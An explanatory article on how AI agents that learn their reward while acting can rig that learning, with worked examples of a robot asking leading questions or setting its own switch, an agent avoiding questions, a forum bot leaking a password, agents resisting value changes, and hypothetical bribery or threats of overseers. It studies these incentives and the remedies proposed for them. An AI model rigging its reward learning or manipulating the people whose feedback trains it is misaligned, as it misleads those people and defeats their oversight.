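# Bias penalties and bias-indifference for agents that can influence the reward they learn

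## Agents that learn their reward while pursuing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it moves towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. In the standard case, a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward from what happened. Writing this function is easy for chess but very hard for a task such as being useful around the house, so researchers often have the agent learn it from people instead.

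An agent that acts for reward while still learning what the reward is can affect what it learns. If one candidate reward function is easier to score well on than another, the agent can gain by steering the learning towards the easier one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described this as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. Two responses are bias penalties, which reduce the agent's reward when it steers the learning, and bias-indifference, which ensures that the agent gains nothing by steering. Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and their co-authors worked out most of the theory between 2010 and 2020.

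A *history* is the record of an agent's actions and observations up to some point, and a *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action given that history. The *environment* is whatever responds to the actions, and it is *partially observed* when the observations leave some of its state hidden. For example, a robot in a kitchen can see the mud on the floor but not what its owner would like done about it. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a hidden state changes with each action according to fixed probabilities, and each observation depends on the state. The post *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* takes a POMDP and removes the reward function. The agent knows how the world works and has a finite list of candidate reward functions, but has to find out which one applies.

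### Learning first, or learning while acting

People can supply evidence about the right reward in several forms. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares reward models (programs that predict the reward) trained on ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions. For ratings, the training adjusts the model until its predictions lie close to the numbers people gave. Demonstrations become comparisons, with the expert's behaviour counted as preferable to random behaviour. For comparisons the common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person shown two answers with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ picks the first with probability

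$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

so that a large gap in reward makes the choice nearly certain and equal rewards make it a coin toss. The training then looks for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's preferences, then train the language model to score well on it. In offline RLHF, all the preference data exist before the second step begins. Similarly, the offline experiments in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) train a reward model on a fixed set of feedback, then train an agent to maximise the learned reward in simulated control tasks. Such an agent may find and exploit mistakes in the reward model, but it cannot change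 the feedback used to train that model, because the feedback was complete before the agent's training began.

In the online form, people keep giving feedback during training, and they judge what the agent has just done. Some researchers want to extend this to deployment. *Position* (2026) argues that an agent which still receives a reward signal after deployment should keep learning from it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which a language model improves from its own experience in use, then is deployed again to gather more. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, which may reveal that the last answer was wrong, and compares the model's original behaviour with what it would have done in hindsight.

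Mixing learning with acting is useful because asking a question is an action, so an agent that finishes learning before it acts can never ask one. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that RLHF discourages an assistant from asking for clarification because it focuses on highly rated single responses. They trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft without telling it the design, which was one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. The assistant inferred the design from its partner's actions. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other surplus blocks. It cut a simulated partner's building actions from about 200 to 158 and did about 27% of the construction.

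An agent that learns its reward function while acting has a motive to steer the learning if its plan spans both, so that it counts the reward it will get under whatever function it ends up with. The human's feedback then becomes a target of optimisation, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) puts it. Learning while acting does not create this motive by itself. Suppose a company retrains a chatbot's reward model every week on users' replies, but trains the chatbot only to score well on the current week's version. The chatbot's objective does not refer to next week's version, so it gains nothing by changing that version through users' replies. The formal setting below describes an agent whose plan spans both learning and acting.

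### The value of a policy when the reward is unknown

An episode lasts $n$ steps. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. The history after $m$ steps is $h_m = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_mo_m$, and $h_n$ is a complete history. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior $\xi$, a probability for each possible environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. A reward function $R$ assigns each complete history a single number, the total reward for the episode.

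The theory represents learning by the *reward posterior* $P(R\mid h_n)$, the probability the agent gives to each candidate $R$ once the history $h_n$ is complete. The learning method might be a question-and-answer session, a study of human behaviour or a switch on the robot's back. The theory uses only the probabilities that the method assigns to the candidates for each complete history.

The value of a policy $\pi$ is then the reward the agent expects under the function it finally learns:

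$$V(h_m,\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h_n)\,R(h_n).$$

The outer sum runs over every way the episode could end, weighted by its probability if the agent follows $\pi$ from $h_m$ onwards. The inner sum scores the whole episode, including early actions, by each candidate reward function, weighted by the agent's belief in that candidate at the end of the episode. Daniel Dewey's 2011 value learner is a precursor of this rule. According to the post *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey's agent also weights each possible future by the utility functions it would hold if that future came about.

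The inner sum, $\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)R(h_n)$, assigns one number to each complete history, so it is itself an ordinary reward function. An agent that maximises $V$ is therefore an ordinary reward maximiser, with no separate drive to find out the truth. A gain in this sum is worth the same to the agent whether it comes from shifting the final posterior towards a candidate that gives high rewards or from scoring better on a candidate already in place. No one can tell from the combined function whether the learning behind it was sound, which is why Armstrong and colleagues criticise learning processes rather than the behaviour of the agents that use them.

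### Bias

The reward posterior covers complete histories only. Halfway through an episode the agent has no official opinion about its reward, although many algorithms need one in order to estimate values as they go. The probabilities it uses in the meantime form the *interim posterior*, $\hat P(R\mid h_m)$, which has to agree with the reward posterior once the history is complete. (*Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* calls it a prior.)

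Defining the interim posterior as the agent's expected final posterior works only if that expectation is the same for every policy. For example, a robot's reward might depend on a switch that it can reach. Before it touches the switch, the expected final probability of "cook" is 1 if the robot is going to set the switch to "cook" and 0 if it is going to set it to "tidy". No fact about the world determines the right interim value, so the designer has to choose one, and one half is the natural choice when nothing favours either setting. The post *Reward function learning* describes the trade-off. An interim posterior that depends on the agent's plans can always equal its own expected later value, but for a process like the switch, one that depends on the history alone cannot.

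*Bias* is the amount by which an action shifts the interim posterior on average:

$$B(R;h_m,a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,\hat P(R\mid h_mao)\;-\;\hat P(R\mid h_m).$$

The first term is the expected interim posterior after the action, taken over what the agent might observe, and the second is the interim posterior before the action. An action's biases add up to zero across all the candidates, since any probability that one candidate gains must come from the others.

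An agent's beliefs can change a lot without any bias. If the agent gives "cook" a probability of one half and asks a question that will settle the matter, its posterior will move by a half, up or down with equal chance, so the expected posterior is still one half. This is an example of conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect in advance that honest evidence will push their belief in a particular direction. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses this principle to explain what an unbiased process is.

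A learning process is *unbiased* if, from every history, the expected final posterior does not depend on the policy the agent follows from there. The interim posterior can then be set to that common value, which gives every action a bias of zero. Armstrong and colleagues state the condition for the average reward function $\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)R$ rather than for the separate probabilities. The two versions are equivalent when there are two distinct candidate reward functions, as in both examples below.

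A stronger property concerns where the answer comes from. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in, so that learning the reward is just learning about the environment. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$, one set for each environment, such that for every complete history

$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

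Every uninfluenceable process is unbiased. To prove this, we average the right-hand side over the ways an episode could end. Each $P(R\mid\mu)$ is constant, so only the beliefs about the environment can vary, and Bayesian beliefs about a fixed fact do not change on average, whatever the agent does. The expected final posterior from $h_m$ is therefore $\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)$, which does not depend on the policy.

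Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate when an agent can influence the reward it learns. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, its learning is uninfluenceable, because the instruction is already there whenever the agent opens the envelope. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write that reward itself.

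Being uninfluenceable prevents an agent from controlling the reward it learns, but doesn't make that reward a good one. *Reward function learning* points out that an agent that never updates is uninfluenceable, as is one that finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite, or one that takes its orders from an infant who answers at random. The post also holds that any learning process that involves human feedback is generally influenceable, and usually biased too, because the agent's actions affect what people say.

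The terminology in this literature is not settled. Older posts, such as *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, write "bias" where later papers write "rigging", so "unbiased" and "unriggable" mean the same thing. *Reward function learning* explains that its author gave up "biasable" because the term was overused. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "uninfluenceable", a name it credits to Armstrong and colleagues, for a process whose expected output is the same regardless of the agent's actions. Under Armstrong and colleagues' own definitions, such a process is unbiased but can still be influenced.

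### A child asks about a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses a running example to distinguish the three kinds of process. A child will become either a banker or a doctor and does not know which is right. It can ask either its mother or its father, but only once, and the answer determines which career is right. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. The example varies only the child's prior over the parents' answers, keeping the learning rule the same.

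| Prior over the parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", half each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations, a quarter each | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unbiased but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor", for certain | 1 | 0 | Biased |

With the first prior, the parents always agree, so the child discovers the same fact about which career is right whichever parent it asks.

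Under the third prior, the child knows both answers beforehand, so it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Bankers earn ten times as much, which gives it a strong incentive to ask its mother. If the interim posterior for "banker" starts at one half, asking the mother has a bias of $+1/2$ and asking the father has a bias of $-1/2$. A designer who expected the child to ask its mother might have started the interim posterior at 1, and then the biases would be 0 and $-1$. The size of a bias therefore depends partly on the starting value the designer chooses, but the difference between the two actions' biases is 1 in both cases.

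Under the second prior, each parent will say "banker" with probability one half, so asking either one introduces no bias. But the child's choice of parent still decides the outcome in worlds where the parents would disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child ends up certain that banking is the right career if it asks its mother, and certain that medicine is if it asks its father. An uninfluenceable process would need one fixed probability of "banker" for that world, and here it would have to be both 1 and 0.

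*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* shows that the process is unbiased exactly when the two worlds in which the parents disagree are equally likely. New information tends to upset this balance. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she favours banking. She is now certain to say "banker", while the father still has a one-half chance of saying it, so the child can change the odds by choosing which parent to ask. With the first prior, the same diary keeps the process unbiased because it tells the child what both parents think, and the two chances change together. Armstrong and colleagues also ran learning agents on a version of this example in a small gridworld.

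### The household robot

A second example is small enough to work through by hand with each method. A household robot has time to cook or tidy, but not both. It has two candidate reward functions and initially gives each a probability of one half of being right. Under "cook", cooking is worth 10 and tidying is worth nothing. Under "tidy", tidying is worth 1 and cooking is worth nothing.

Before it starts work, the robot can ask its owner a plain question, which gets "cook" half the time and "tidy" half the time. It can instead ask a leading question, such as "Shall I make you a nice dinner?", which gets "cook" 90% of the time. Either question carries a penalty of 0.1 for time and trouble. The robot can also set its own switch, with no penalty. The learning rule sets the final probability of "cook" to 1 if the answer or switch setting is "cook", and to 0 if it is "tidy". The rule does not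 depend on how that result came about. If the robot neither asks nor touches the switch, the probability stays at one half.

| What the robot does | Cost | Expected posterior for "cook" afterwards | Bias towards "cook" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asks the plain question | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asks the leading question | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
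| Sets the switch to "tidy" | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The switch is a cheat because its position carries no information about the owner. The leading question is closer to what a real system might do, because a person answers it. But suppose the plain question reveals what owners want, so that half of them want cooking. Even if they all answer "cook" to the leading question, they account for only 50 of the 90 percentage points. The other 40 must come from owners who wanted the house tidied.

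## How an agent gains by shifting its reward posterior

### Expected reward at each level of belief

What the household robot can gain by steering its learning depends on how much reward it can expect at each level of belief. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to "cook", and suppose it has to start work without learning anything more. Cooking then brings $10q$ on average and tidying brings $1-q$, so the best it can expect is

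$$L(q)=\max(10q,\;1-q).$$

Tidying is the better choice only when $q$ is below 1/11. Now suppose the robot is about to find out, for free and with certainty, which function is right. With probability $q$ it will cook and get 10, and otherwise it will tidy and get 1, so it expects

$$U(q)=10q+(1-q)=1+9q.$$

Plotted against $q$, $L$ falls slightly from 1 to 10/11 at $q=1/11$, then climbs to 10. $U$ is the straight line joining its two ends. The post *Learning values versus indifference* draws this graph for any two candidate functions. It treats the lines for "only cook" and "only tidy" as a lower bound, because an agent may also have compromises available. If the robot could do a little of both jobs, for a reward of 6 under "cook" and 0.8 under "tidy", that plan would be worth $0.8+5.2q$. It would be the best choice for $q$ between about 0.03 and 0.17, so it would raise $L$ in that range and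 leave both ends unchanged.

$L$ is convex, which means that a straight line drawn between any two of its points never passes below the curve. For a fixed plan, expected reward changes along a straight line as $q$ varies, because $q$ only changes the weights on two fixed numbers. $L$ is the highest of these lines at each $q$, so as $q$ grows it can only switch to lines with a greater slope, and so bend upwards. *Guarded learning* proves convexity by showing that each plan's line touches the curve where that plan is best and never rises above it, because no plan can beat the best one. The proof assumes that reward depends only on what the agent does. If the owner treated an undecided robot better than a decided one, for example, a plan's value could depend on $q$ in other ways, and the curve might not be convex.

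*Learning values versus indifference* derives the same result from the value of information. Suppose an agent at $q$ is about to receive news that will move it to either $q_1$ or $q_2$, whose probability-weighted average is $q$. The agent can ignore the news and do what it would have done without it, so the news cannot lower its expected reward. The average of $L(q_1)$ and $L(q_2)$, with the same weights, is therefore at least $L(q)$, which means that $L$ is convex.

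### Three incentives

The gap between the two curves is the robot's incentive to learn. At $q=1/2$, the robot expects 5 without information and 5.5 with perfect information. The extra 0.5 comes from the half of cases where it would otherwise have cooked for an owner who wanted a tidy house. The gap is widest at the corner, where the robot has no preference between the two jobs, and falls to zero at the ends, where the robot is already certain.

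The robot would also gain 0.5 by tossing a coin and setting its switch to match, because its learning rule treats the switch as final. This gives it an incentive to settle its reward at random, which a penalty on bias alone would not remove, because the expected posterior stays at one half. Tossing the coin also avoids the 0.1 loss from asking the plain question.

The incentive to bias comes from the slope of $U$. Each percentage point of probability the robot shifts towards "cook" is worth 0.09, so a shift of less than six points is worth as much as the most it could gain from honest learning. The table gives the results for a robot that starts at one half and then does the job its posterior favours. The last column scores the same behaviour by what owners wanted, assuming that the plain question reveals their wishes and that everyone who wants cooking also answers "cook" to the leading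 question.

| What the robot does first | Reward it expects | Average reward by owners' real wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Asks the plain question | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Asks the leading question | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 10 | 5 |

The leading question raises the robot's expected reward by 4.0 compared with doing nothing. This gain is 0.5 from removing its uncertainty plus 3.6 from the 40-point bias, minus 0.1 for asking. Judged by what the owners actually want, the leading question is 0.4 worse than the plain question, because 40 in every 100 owners get a dinner when they wanted tidying. The robot's calculation leaves out this loss because the robot ends up giving "tidy" a probability of zero in those 40 homes.

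The incentives to learn and to bias can exist separately. Suppose one plan were best under both candidate reward functions, for instance because the only job available was cooking. $L$ would then be a straight line and the robot would have nothing to learn. But if that plan scored 10 under one function and 1 under the other, the robot would gain by shifting its posterior towards the first. *Learning values versus indifference* traces the motive to manipulate to this difference between the endpoint values. If tidying were also worth 10, $U$ would be flat and the robot would have no reason to prefer either answer. It would still have a reason to force one, because setting the switch would bring 10 and asking the plain question would bring only 9.9.

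Most actions that teach an agent something will also shift its expected posterior a little. *guarded learning* suggests that designers probably wouldn't mind an action that leaves the agent certain of one candidate with probability 0.51 and of the other with probability 0.49, since the agent learns a great deal for a very small bias. In the robot's case, such an action would be worth 5.59 before costs, with 0.5 of the gain coming from becoming certain and 0.09 from bias. For the switch, 0.5 of the gain comes from certainty and 4.5 from bias.

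### Refusing to ask

An agent can also bias its learning by avoiding a question. If the robot already knows that its owner will say "tidy", asking would take its posterior from one half to zero and leave it with a reward of 0.9 after the deduction for asking. It calculates that cooking without asking is worth 5, so it doesn't ask. This is possible because the learning rule changes the posterior only when the owner answers, even if the robot can already predict the answer.

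Armstrong and colleagues found this behaviour in a gridworld of twelve squares, where the child from the career example is an agent that can move. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for collecting the money, the doctor function gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 each turn. An agent that has asked neither parent assigns each function a probability of one half. The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and repeated each training run 1,000 times.

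In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's prior reflected this. The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking anyone, for an expected reward of $\tfrac12\times10-0.1=4.9$. Under the doctor function, which either parent would have confirmed, the same behaviour scored $-0.1$. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.7. A second agent, built to use the answer the mother would give whether or not it asked her, went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

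### Choices that are worse under every candidate

In the examples so far, the agent gains under one candidate at the expense of the other. A biased learner may also choose an action that is worse under every candidate. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the version of the career example in which the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The episode consists only of the question, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1 whichever parent the child asks. They then add a penalty of 1 under both functions for asking the mother.

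| Whom the child asks | Score under "banker" | Score under "doctor" | Function it learns | Reward it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father gives 1 more reward whichever reward function is right. But the child asks its mother, because it will get 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. It would still ask her with any penalty below 9.

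The gridworld agent learned to do something similar. With the same two parents, its best policy was to walk to the mother, hear the answer it already expected, and walk back to the money, which took five turns and earned 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker function and lost less under the doctor function. The agent took the longer route because only the mother's answer could raise its probability of "banker" to 1.

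*Reward function learning* gives an example in which an agent influences which reward function it learns after it has done the work. A robot can cook two pizzas, for a reward of 1 under a cooking function, or wash a floor, which is rewarded under a washing function. It loses 0.05 for each turn it stays active. It can also push a lever that makes cooking the right function. Its best policy is to cook the pizzas and then push the lever, which scores 0.8 under the cooking function and $-0.2$ under the washing function. Cooking and then stopping would score higher under both, at 0.95 and $-0.05$. However, without the lever the robot would still be undecided between the two functions at the end, and would count only the average of the two scores, 0.45. The only effect of walking to the lever and pushing it is to justify the cooking afterwards.

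The lever also causes a problem for training. When the robot cooks, its interim posterior is one half, so an algorithm that credits each step with the reward it appears to earn at the time gives the pizzas half their eventual value. The post concludes that Q-learning cannot in general train a biased learner of this kind, because valuing any one action requires seeing the whole episode. The career gridworld avoids this problem because each episode ends as soon as the agent collects the money or the stethoscope.

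A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave an example in which an agent learns its reward function from a person's reaction. The agent can give someone heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a function that assigns $-1$ to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better by 2 under both functions, but the agent gives the heroin without asking because that earns it 5 instead of 1.

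### Why an unbiased learner never does this

Armstrong and colleagues define the fault strictly. One policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if, from some history onwards, its best possible outcome scores lower than the other policy's worst possible outcome under every candidate reward function.

A weaker definition based on averages would class sensible behaviour as bad. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* compares doing nothing with finding out which of two reward functions is right and then maximising it. Suppose that each is equally likely to be right, and that maximising either one adds 1 to its own score and takes 2 off the other's. Each function then scores $-0.5$ on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But finding out always adds 1 to the right function's score, and only the wrong function's score falls.

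Armstrong and colleagues prove (Proposition 6) that an agent with an unbiased learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows a policy that maximises its value. The proof is by contradiction. Let $\pi^*$ be the agent's optimal policy, and suppose a rival policy $\pi$ beats it with certainty. For each candidate reward function $R$, the worst score of $\pi$ is then above the best score of $\pi^*$, so a threshold $g(R)$ can be set between them. The threshold for a mixture of candidates is the average of their thresholds, weighted as in the mixture. Whatever mixture the agent ends up believing in, $\pi$ scores above the threshold for that mixture and $\pi^*$ scores below it.

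Averaged over all the ways the episode could end, the value of $\pi$ is above the pass mark for its average final mixture, and the value of $\pi^*$ is below the pass mark for its own. In an unbiased process, every policy has the same average final mixture, so the two pass marks are equal. The value of $\pi$ is therefore higher than that of $\pi^*$, which is impossible if $\pi^*$ is optimal.

The career example shows where this argument fails for a biased process. Suppose the pass mark is 9.5 for "banker" and 0.5 for "doctor". If the child asks the father, it gets the doctor function and a score of 1, which passes. If it asks the mother, it gets the banker function and a score of 9, which fails. The child still prefers the 9, because choosing the mother also changes the pass mark from 0.5 to 9.5.

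### Why every biased process is close to doing it

A biased process does not always lead the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. Without the penalty, the child loses nothing by asking its mother, and the household robot loses nothing by setting its free switch. But by Theorem 7 in the same paper, a learning process is biased if and only if the agent's optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty under some *affine relabelling*. Such a relabelling replaces every candidate reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two candidates becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. The learning rule stays the same, so evidence that used to point to a candidate now points to its replacement.

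To prove that a biased process has such a relabelling, Armstrong and colleagues take the last point in an episode at which the agent's choice of action can still change the expected reward function. At that point, some two actions $a$ and $a'$ lead to different expected reward functions. The replacement functions depend only on what the agent does there, and they all give 1 less for $a$ than for $a'$. The construction sets the level of each function so that the function the agent expects to learn after $a$ gives 1 for $a$, and the function it expects to learn after $a'$ gives 0 for $a'$. Any other action at that point also gets 0. The agent therefore takes $a$, although $a'$ is better by 1 under every replacement function.

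In the career example, $a$ is asking the mother and $a'$ is asking the father. The new banker function gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new doctor function gives $-1$ and 0. The child asks its mother and gets 1, since asking its father would make it a doctor and give it 0. The example with the penalty has the same form, with scores of 9 and 10 under "banker" and 0 and 1 under "doctor".

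Conversely, relabelling an unbiased process leaves it unbiased, because averaging the relabelled mixtures gives the same result as relabelling their average. By Proposition 6, the relabelled process therefore allows no sacrifice.

The theorem shows only that some damaging set of rewards exists, not how often a biased agent would meet one in practice. The household robot's rewards are already close to such a set. If the leading question always got the answer "cook", the robot would lose 0.1 by asking it and then cook, scoring 9.9 under "cook" and $-0.1$ under "tidy". Cooking at once would score higher under both, at 10 and 0. The robot would still ask, because it expects 9.9 if it asks and 5 if it doesn't.

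### A form of wireheading

An agent is *wireheading* when it gets reward by interfering with whatever determines the reward, instead of doing the task. The usual example is a machine that overwrites its own reward signal. Biased learning lets an agent get the same result through its ordinary actions, including conversation.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a bot that guards the private part of an online forum. The forum rewards it for admitting users who have a right to enter, which a user proves by typing the password. At first the bot can only check what users type, so it learns whether they have that right but cannot influence the answer. Its designers then let it send a fixed message asking for the password, and it still cannot influence the answer. Finally, they let it send any message. The most rewarding policy is now to tell every user the password and admit them all.

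The reward rule and the password check stay the same, but the bot's actions can now determine what it is supposed to find out. Knowing the password, though arguably always a poor measure of permission to enter, worked as long as nobody who had it had a reason to hand it out. Once the bot can write freely, its reward gives it that reason. A designer could easily let the bot write freely without noticing that this affects the learning process.

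Everitt and colleagues treat this problem as a form of reward function tampering. They argue that if people keep updating the reward function, it is in effect the output of a learning process that takes user data as input. Tampering can then become an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it leads to more reward. One way to remove this goal is to make the learning process unbiased, but the forum bot's last upgrade violates that condition.

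### When agents manipulate the selection of their values

Armstrong had set out conditions for this behaviour in the 2015 paper on motivated value selection. The paper considers agents that assign each possible utility function a probability of being correct and update it by Bayes' rule. It lists ways such an agent could get the answers it wants. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use words that it and they understand differently. It could also exploit the trolley problem. People tend to respond differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar, so an agent that generalises from examples could ask about whichever case would produce the example it wanted. In extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer itself.

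In Armstrong's own example, "Cake or Death", an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent gives a probability of one half to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is correct. In the paper's first version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking one cake, worth 0.5 by its present values, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths for 1.5, so it avoids asking. An agent like this generally resists any change to its values, because its later self will act on the new ones.

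The remedy is to judge each future by the values the agent will hold in it. Asking is then worth $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times3=2$, more than the 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks. The value formula for reward learners already does this, because it uses the reward posterior at the end of the episode. Judging futures this way removes the resistance to learning but leaves the agent open to bias. If the agent works out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If its options were to make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead try to make the answer "cake", and would accept some loss to do so.

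Armstrong concludes that this manipulation can happen whenever an agent can predictably influence which way its values change. Preventing it requires that no action has any bias. The paper calls this rule "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with conservation of expected evidence.

That rule is too weak when a statement mixes facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is the easy one just before it acts. Without any moral information, it expects to make three of the easy thing, for $\tfrac12\times3=1.5$. Suppose also that a reliable source can tell it that the moral option is the hard one. If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing for a reward of 1, which is less than 1.5, so it avoids the source. The statement favours neither cake nor death, and the expected probability of each stays at one half whether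 or not the agent listens. But if cake is the easy option, the agent will end up certain that "death" is the correct value if it listened, and will still give it probability one half if it didn't. In the later terminology, this process is unbiased but influenceable.

Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it holds conditional on every fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u\text{ is correct}\mid h,a)\big]=P(u\text{ is correct}\mid h)\quad\text{for every utility }u\text{ and action }a.$$

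An agent that satisfies this condition, and judges its future actions by its future values, gains nothing by avoiding or arranging moral information. It still asks questions when the answers would improve its decisions, but it places no extra value on knowing what is right. Designers might want to add a drive to know what is right, at least early on, but Armstrong warns that this would bring back some incentive to avoid learning. An agent rewarded for being sure of its values would have a reason to avoid someone who might talk it out of them.

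The paper gives no method for building an agent that meets the condition, and suggests that a rule covering every possible fact may be too strong to be useful. It instead describes an agent that receives extra rewards to cancel whatever it would gain or lose when its values change.

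## Whether Bayesian learners and current-estimate learners avoid the problem

Critics of Armstrong's argument have replied that a well-designed agent would not need extra rewards of this kind. One reply is that a learner that follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction, so it gains nothing by trying. Another is that an agent can judge each plan by its present estimate of the reward and update that estimate only afterwards, so it has no reason to influence what the estimate becomes.

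### What Bayes' rule guarantees

Suppose an agent takes an action $a$, hears an answer $o$ and updates its belief about which reward function $R$ is right. Averaged over the answers it might hear, its new belief is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,P(R\mid o,a)=\sum_o P(R,o\mid a)=P(R\mid a)=P(R).$$

The first equality holds only if the agent predicts answers with the same probabilities that it uses to interpret them. The last equality holds only if the action has no effect on which reward function is right. Under those two conditions, the agent's average belief does not change, a property called conservation of expected evidence. The household robot's learning rule violates this property because it treats the answer "cook" as conclusive regardless of how the robot obtained it.

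A Bayesian household robot that asks the leading question and hears "cook" would raise its belief that the owner wants cooking only to 5/9, because only 50 of every 90 owners who give that answer want cooking. Hearing "tidy" would lower the belief to zero. The robot's average belief after asking is $0.9\times\tfrac59=\tfrac12$, the same as before. After "cook" it expects about 5.56 from cooking, and after "tidy" it gets 1 from tidying, so the leading question is worth 5.0 after subtracting the 0.1 for asking. The plain question is still worth 5.4 and setting the switch is worth 5, so the robot asks the plain question. Its valuations now match how well each action serves the owners.

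### A game in which the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a Bayesian learner of this kind into a two-player game. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. In the cooperative version (CIRL), which later papers call an assistance game, a human and a robot act together. The right reward function is determined by a parameter $\theta$, which is drawn at the start from a prior that both players know and never changes. Only the human sees its value. At each step both players see the state of the world and choose their actions, and both earn the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$.

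The human has a reason to teach the robot because they share the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the human can make two office items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. With $\theta=0.52$, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that copied this preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the preference is nearly balanced and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

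Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to remember nothing about the past except its current belief about $\theta$. Neither player can alter $\theta$, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues agree that nobody can manipulate such a process. The dispute is about whether a real person has a fixed $\theta$ for the robot to discover. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preference change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds.

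### Can the robot make the human confirm an easy reward?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, objected that CIRL hardly models the human except as an agent that knows the reward function. Armstrong argued that if a robot assumes people are perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate them, it could force a person to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

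Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that no Bayesian agent would do this. Suppose that, in the robot's model, only a real preference for death can cause someone to say they like it. The robot then takes such a statement as proof of the preference. But under the same model, the robot cannot expect to change what people say, so it has no reason to try. Christiano thought manipulation would arise only if the designers dictated how the robot updates on each statement without modelling where statements come from, or if they made people's preferences depend on the robot's actions. He expected them to do neither.

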